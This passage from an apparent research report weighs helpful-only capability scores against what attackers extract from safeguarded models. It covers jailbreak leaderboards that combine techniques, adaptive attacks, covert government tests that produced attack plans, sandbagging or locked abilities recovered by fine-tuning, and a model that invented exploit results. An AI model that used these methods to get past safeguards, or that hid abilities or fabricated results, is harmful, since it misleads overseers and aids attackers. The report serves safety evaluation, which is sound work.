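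They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so needs no examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse in math, where the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reward.

The results suggest that if a helpful-only model scores low because of sandbagging or leftover refusals, an attacker who can fine-tune it may need only a few good examples to get better performance. The developer can easily run the same fine-tuning as a check, and a low score is hard to trust without it. The check is less reliable for abilities beyond what human experts can demonstrate, because testers would have no good examples and would have to rely on reinforcement learning.

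Abilities hidden in real models may also be harder to recover than the ones in these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the models to do the tasks well and then hid the ability. That training probably made the ability easier to recover. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. The experiments don't measure what a model could gain from tools or from learning something new.

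### What the attacker's access allows

Attackers who have the weights can train their own helpful-only copy further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. METR's 2024 report recommends a safety margin for later improvements, particularly in case someone steals the weights.

A customer of a fine-tuning service could upload the few good examples that recover a hidden ability, but would have less control over the training method.

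Attackers who can only prompt a model can still use tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and larger token budgets, so the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured are available to them too. To exceed a helpful-only model's score, they have to raise their own score by more with these methods than the safeguards lower it.

Developers have large advantages over all of these attackers. OpenAI used its own training software on gpt-oss, along with biology data that Wallace and colleagues think a novice would lack the expertise to assemble. Developers also know more about their models than outsiders do. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, elicitation and expected abilities. Even with these advantages, a multimillion-dollar effort added only 2 to 9 points to gpt-oss's helpful-only biology scores, so most attackers would probably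 gain less from their own training.

These advantages matter only if the developer uses them in the test. A developer must divide its time and computation among many tasks before release, while an attacker can devote all of its resources to one. The risk of underestimating what an attacker can extract is therefore greatest for long projects where the model can check its work as it goes, such as finding software vulnerabilities. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores across a range of computing budgets, which would at least show whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

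## What have outside testers and real attackers obtained?

Outside testers have obtained harmful answers from all four of the most used chatbots, but the effort required varies greatly. In July 2026, one team estimated that finding a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58, and the team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Most such tests record whether a model complied, not how good its help was, so their results can't be compared directly with a helpful-only score. Known attackers have used AI mostly to work faster and attack more targets. Nearly all the misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved models weaker than Fable 5.

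### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

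Timm and colleagues tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half have an openly stated harmful aim. They first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. They then tested those that succeeded on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that passed this second round on all 72. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain, or 54 of 72.

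| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-designed ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $58 figure for Grok is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, although FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes it as enough for an attack that worked across every domain. In biology, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

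Zero successes in 1,000 random draws suggests that fewer than about 0.4% of all combinations work. With more than 100 million combinations, several hundred thousand could still work.

The grading could also have hidden some universal jailbreaks. An AI grader scored every response, and when FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of them by hand, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. False alarms were rare, at 2.3%. If the grader missed successes at the same rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, the same jailbreak would score about 67% and not count. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are probably too low.

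A more important limitation for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two best-defended models, is that the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but they cost too much to run on this scale.

The test also did not check whether the answers were correct. To count as a success, a response had to comply, stay on the subject, and contain at least half of the harmful items on a checklist. The checklists came from the answers of a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a response could earn credit for repeating that model's mistakes. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little because the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable. They cite Zhu and colleagues, who tested only Claude models. The successful jailbreaks in this test were of Grok and Gemini,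 and how much ability those models lose when jailbroken is unknown.

### Attacks that adapt to refusals

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later on Fable 5.1. The attacker was an open-weight model without refusals. The 7,826 harmful requests ranged from hate speech and fraud to cyberattacks. Five AI models from different companies judged each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the response was harmful.

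| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of a single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success of fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Search and persuasion attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a response | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

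Fixed disguises almost never worked, which is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 using attacks that don't adapt. Adaptive search did better. It succeeded less against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, almost entirely because Fable 5 more often returned nothing. Franco distinguishes this from being hard to break, which is right for understanding the model. But an attacker who gets no answer has extracted nothing, so the 5.0% better describes what this attacker obtained.

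Some of the empty responses may have come from Fable 5's classifiers, which make API requests fail when they fire. The results by subject are consistent with that. On cybersecurity requests, adaptive search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5, whose classifiers cover cybersecurity. Franco did not model the full set of filters and monitoring around a production model, and he expects they would lower real-world success further.

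In all, Franco confirmed 620 harmful responses from Fable 5. This is compatible with FAR.AI's count of zero, because FAR.AI was looking for a single method that works on most requests in a domain, while Franco counted every request on which any attack succeeded. One success is enough for someone who wants a single abusive message, but a weapons project needs many answers on the same subject, so FAR.AI's stricter measure is more relevant to the most serious risks.

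The attacks failed on the great majority of requests, so Franco's results support a weaker claim than his conclusion that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. The absolute success rates depend on the judges, which rated between 20% and 66.5% of the flagged responses harmful. When Franco required all five judges to agree, the combined success rate for search and persuasion fell from 2.7% to 0.8% for Fable 5 and from 8.2% to 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 remained the most robust of the three models under every judging rule.

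Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on the older Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for each version, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, developers and customers can't assume that a new version is at least as hard to jailbreak as the last.

Consumer chatbots also vary widely in how well they resist attacks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four of them in long conversations about the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. About a third of the attacks produced harmful content. On one request, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation at the start, and ChatGPT fell in between.

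### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did more than the other testers to check whether the help was usable. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of that year. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or removing information. The investigators got around them with common techniques, and in less than 12 hours per platform they obtained information that GAO judged good enough to plan an attack.

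*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, but these prompts failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they improvised in response to the answers. They then consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and checked whether buying the materials would trigger reporting rules. They did not build anything and could not verify every step.

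GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the uplift was mostly in speed. But GAO's outline of its method includes no comparison group working without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators tested each platform only once. GAO did not disclose which company's product gave which result. It ran the tests before Fable 5 existed, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

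According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. But GAO judged that the conversations as a whole contained enough information to plan an attack. Acceptable answers can add up to a harmful result, as in a decomposition attack, so a per-response success rate like Franco's could underestimate what a patient user obtains.

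One company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day after the tests, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

Both scenarios involve conventional attacks. Timm and colleagues say developers have put the most effort into safeguards for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so GAO's success doesn't show that the same investigators could have obtained a similar plan for a biological attack.

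Experts who have tested chatbots on biology disagree with the developers about how much the answers would help an attacker. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that scientists shared transcripts in which chatbots described how to obtain and use biological weapons. An AI company had hired one of these scientists, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a product before release. According to SFist (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. Other experts said that an attack would still take considerable expertise. Transcripts can prove that a model complied, but not how much closer its answers would bring a novice to a working weapon.

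### Why these results don't fit beside a helpful-only score

A helpful-only test usually measures how many answers are right, whereas FAR.AI and Franco measured how many requests got a harmful response. If a helpful-only model answers 80% of a set of expert questions correctly, and a jailbreak gets the production model to answer 75% of them, those two figures don't show how many of the production model's answers are correct.

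- If the jailbreak does not reduce the model's ability, the attacker gets correct answers to 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the questions.
- If it removes 92% of the ability, as the worst attack in the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues did, the attacker gets 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.08 ≈ 5%.

At the same compliance rate, a helpful-only score could be slightly too high or sixteen times too high. Repeated attempts could raise both figures.

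In GAO's test, experts did assess the quality of the plans, but nobody gave a helpful-only model the same assignment. The investigators also had a rule to stop as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information. That was sensible for showing that safeguards could fail, but it means the results don't show how much more the investigators could have obtained by continuing.

### The dispute over Fable 5

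In June 2026, a disagreement about what one jailbreak had extracted led the US government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic had released both on June 9. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and that the government had not objected.

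On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios's sources said the report showed access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

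Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and offered no details of the threat. The Decoder reports that the White House sent the written order at 5:20 p.m. and that the 90-minute deadline came after it. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

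The order imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar, wrote in a post reported by Fortune (2026) that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem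 or pausing access. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor did not name its sources, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She thought the government had badly overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. The model was meant to help with such questions, so on this view Amazon had not found a jailbreak.

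In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. To test how much the technique had extracted, Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

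The government seems to have judged the jailbreak by what the underlying model could do. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Treating a helpful-only model's score as the attacker's score relies on the same reasoning. Anthropic instead judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it, which was no more than a user could get from Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.8. By that measure, the score of an unrestricted Mythos would have greatly overestimated what the researchers extracted.

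Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Fable 5's success on a task that Haiku 4.5 can also do doesn't show whether the same prompting would release abilities that only Fable 5 has. Anthropic says it would not, because the technique only worked on borderline requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The company does not describe trying the technique on harder tasks, and it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government did not need proof of serious harm to worry about a possible breach in a model it considered uniquely dangerous.

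The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5." Fable 5 returned on July 1.

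Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### What real attackers have done

Unlike most testers, real attackers have to complete an operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers claimed to be doing defensive security testing and split the work into tasks that looked routine.

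Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. A helpful-only model might well have made the same mistakes, since they were failures of ability rather than refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the victims, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

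Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of AI was writing malware or similar attack tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Later cases cover a wider range of harms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) notes that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. Users in Yemen tried to build missiles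 with Claude's help and failed, according to ABC News.

Anthropic assesses uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth. It argues that AI's ability to produce exploits gets too much attention, and that the larger risk is that attackers can carry out every stage of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer people. Capability benchmarks measure this poorly, because a helpful-only model's score on hard exploits reflects the hardest task it can do, and a criminal may benefit more from a mediocre model that does many easy tasks at once.

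The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and there the attackers were trying to copy the model. Anthropic calls this illicit distillation, which means collecting large numbers of a model's answers and training another model on them to reproduce its abilities. The copy runs outside Anthropic's safeguards, but it would probably be weakest on subjects where those safeguards kept the original from answering.

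Some of the biological misuse reflects an earlier judgment about what the models could do. According to WDBO, Anthropic said its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it had given them less stringent safeguards, aimed mainly at novices.

The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it. Experts who read some of the conversations considered the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The accuracy of the answers suggests that the model lost little of its ability when these users got past its safeguards, but nobody has reported whether any of them could have acted on what they learned.

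All of these cases come from users whom a developer caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Attackers who avoided detection or ran a model on their own machines do not appear in its records, and they may have obtained more.

### Strong safeguards or limited testers?

Outsiders may have obtained so little from the best-defended models because the safeguards work, or because the testers had less time, money and skill than a determined adversary would have. FAR.AI's comparison is the best evidence that the safeguards work. The same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers' effort was about the same for each model, so it can't explain the difference.

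Effort mattered a great deal on the weaker systems. An expert's choices raised the share of working combinations from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. GAO's investigators failed with prewritten prompts but succeeded by improvising. For products like these, an unskilled tester's poor result is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get, and a developer would be unwise to assume that such an attacker would score far below the helpful-only model.

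The same expert guidance made no difference on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that the safeguards can stop a competent attacker with a modest budget, which probably describes most attackers, but not that they would stop a state. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 is far below the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed for an attacker in its gpt-oss study. Experienced testers have also found an attack that got past the classifiers on earlier Claude models with almost no loss in the models' ability. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thinks that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

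The misuse record is also hard to interpret because Fable 5's safeguards may not explain its near absence from Anthropic's September cases. The model was available for only about 66 of the 274 days the cases cover. Attackers may also not have needed it, since older models were already useful for their purposes and had weaker safeguards.

Attackers can generally choose among models. If Fable 5 refuses to help, they can try Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they will do best with whichever model is most capable with its safeguards in place. Effective safeguards limit what attackers can get from one developer's model, but attackers may still get comparable help from another's.

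## How can a helpful-only result be turned into an estimate of risk?

A helpful-only score measures what a model can do on a test, but risk depends on what people manage to do with the model. To estimate risk, a developer has to find out how much an unrestricted model helps people beyond the tools they already have, and how much of that help remains when they have to get past safeguards. In trials, people with AI have generally written better plans and answered more biology questions than people without it, but in the largest laboratory trial they did not complete significantly more of the work.

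### Written plans

In July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven AI developers that had an uplift trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of companies' safety practices. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

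Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Refusals could not have limited their results much, because the study was meant to measure the most the model could contribute.

Anthropic ran a harder trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. The twelve participants who used a helpful-only version averaged 4.3 such mistakes, while the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The helpful-only group's protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic would have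 considered an average below 1.8 mistakes notable.

Participants in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and all of the groups were small, so differences of about a point between models mean little. The helpful-only model averaged 4.0 over five attempts by itself, and the biologists who worked with it did no better.

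For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had a helpful-only snapshot with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. Another exercise used the final model, because the task was defensive and unlikely to cause refusals. Six two-person teams designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists, which Anthropic considered its strongest evidence that the model can replace rare expertise. But if all six teams had been equally good, teams with generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly. Instead, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

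The small number of experts behind such estimates remains a problem. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic that the newer Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace world-leading weapons specialists. But it objects that this conclusion depends on the subjective judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings.

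### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people using ordinary models instead of unrestricted ones. The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 biology novices to work on eight sets of difficult problems. Some participants could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

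AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

Safeguards seem to have hindered these participants very little. In the study's analysis of their written responses, 89.6% of those with AI gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure would also include people who never ran into a refusal or never mentioned one. The problems tested knowledge that could be misused, but participants did not have to ask for a weapon, so many requests may not have triggered the safeguards.

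The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. On a broader set of laboratory questions, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. A helpful-only benchmark score would therefore overestimate what such users get, even if no safeguard stopped them. The novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had found its questions posted online.

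An attacker could avoid some of this loss by letting the model do more of the work. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to perform better. Deferring works for questions on a screen, but not for steps someone has to carry out by hand.

### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It showed no uplift, but even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, so there was little room for improvement.

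Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received no protocols or technical training. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half had only the internet.

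The models were standard ones run without safety classifiers, not helpful-only models. The main difficulties Hong and colleagues describe are wrong answers and poor prompting, not refusals. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A helpful-only model would probably have had the same problems.

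| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells was close. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps in the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

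The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models are now more than a year old, and real attackers may be more skilled with AI than the participants, who had four hours of training.

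The Scale AI and Active Site studies used models from the same period, so the difference in their results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Good on-screen answers did not readily lead to successful laboratory work. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test scores for a similar reason. It argues that getting a model's best scientific work still takes expertise in both science and AI. This is a stronger reason to discount a helpful-only score for novices than for a team of trained biologists.

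### A safety case built on time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by combining the results of uplift trials on a helpful-only model with an estimate of how much safeguards would slow an attacker, which those trials do not measure. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose helpful-only model is dangerous and who must argue that the model is safe enough to release with safeguards.

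Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the protected model to answer them. The developer records how long each red-teamer takes and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the helpful-only model gives), so a jailbreak that ruins the answers scores low. Red-teamers keep working even when a real attacker would have lost their account, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

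The developer then estimates risk in the same way for no AI, the helpful-only model and the protected model:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift from releasing the protected model is R with that model minus R with no AI.

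The red team's results link the protected model to the helpful-only one:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_helpful-only(r/Q)

An attacker with the helpful-only model makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. With the protected model, the attacker needs E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success, because they must also get those requests past the safeguards.

In a made-up example, ten people a year attempt an attack, and the safeguards double the time that everything takes. Someone who spends 60 days with the protected model therefore gets as far as someone who spends 30 days with the helpful-only one.

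| Time the attacker will spend | Attackers per year | Success with no AI | Success with helpful-only model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 days | 3 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 120 days | 1 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.32 expected successes a year (0.37 − 0.05). With them, it adds 0.09, about 72% less. The attackers in this example lose no answer quality, so the safeguards reduce risk only because most people give up before they have spent enough time. A developer can therefore have good reason to think its safeguards work even when the jailbreak tax is zero.

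In the same example, the protection can disappear quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because E(r) falls toward zero and the uplift returns to 0.32. In a report on its own safeguards, Anthropic called public and highly effective universal jailbreaks the most important version of this threat. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, but that delay depends on the settings they chose.

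Several inputs are weak. The number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances without AI all come from expert judgment, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much data for checking it. The chance of success with the helpful-only model comes from capability tests. If that model was damaged, or the developer elicited its capabilities poorly, the risk estimate will be too low.

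The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. That assumption fails if someone splits up a task or takes the difficult questions to another company's AI. The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out the possibility that AI encourages more people to try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose cautious values to compensate. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, and works poorly for harms that need just a few answers, because the developer would have no time to respond.

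### How serious is a particular jailbreak?

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer has to decide how much that one technique matters. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on four scores:

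- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level results, or for greatly speeding up experts' work. The score is lower if many of the results are wrong and only an expert could tell which.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. It is zero for a technique that works on a single vulnerability.
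- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily attackers could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, and that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score zero.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Anthropic can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

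Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could have found it. Today the same jailbreak, with the same output, provides no capability gain and rates 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

A helpful-only score has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what attackers could do without the model. If a helpful-only model solves 60% of a set of tasks and a freely available model solves 58%, access to the helpful-only model adds at most two percentage points. If the free model solves only 20%, access could add 40. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in the dispute over Fable 5.

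The same ability could count as a large gain or none depending on the baseline, so anyone comparing uplift claims needs to know which baseline the developer used. If the baseline is the models currently available, an ability's capability gain can fall to zero as all companies' models improve, even though an attacker can do as much harm with it as before. For its biological tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. A current baseline is more useful for deciding whether blocking one jailbreak will stop anyone, while a fixed one is better for tracking how much AI has added to the danger overall.

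### A worked estimate

A simple formula can show when a helpful-only score is too high or too low. It is illustrative and leaves out much of what determines risk:

extractable score = H × (1 − t) × (1 + g)

H is the helpful-only score, t is the jailbreak tax, and g is the elicitation gain, the proportion by which outsiders improve on the developer's elicitation. This is the earlier formula, A = H + d − j + e, with the losses and gains written as proportions and the two versions assumed to be equal in ability (d = 0).

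Suppose the helpful-only score H is 60% and g is 15%. If the jailbreak tax is 8%, the attacker scores 0.60 × 0.92 × 1.15 = 63.5%, so H is an underestimate. If the tax is 40%, the attacker scores 0.60 × 0.60 × 1.15 = 41.4%, so H is a large overestimate.

The helpful-only score is an underestimate whenever (1 − t)(1 + g) is greater than 1, or equivalently when

g > t / (1 − t)

| Jailbreak tax | Extractable score if g = 15% | Elicitation gain needed to exceed H |
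|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67.6% | 2.0% |
| 8% | 63.5% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 41.4% | 66.7% |

These taxes are close to those Zhu and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.6 for the strongest jailbreak on short questions, the average jailbreak on short questions, and the average jailbreak on agent tasks.

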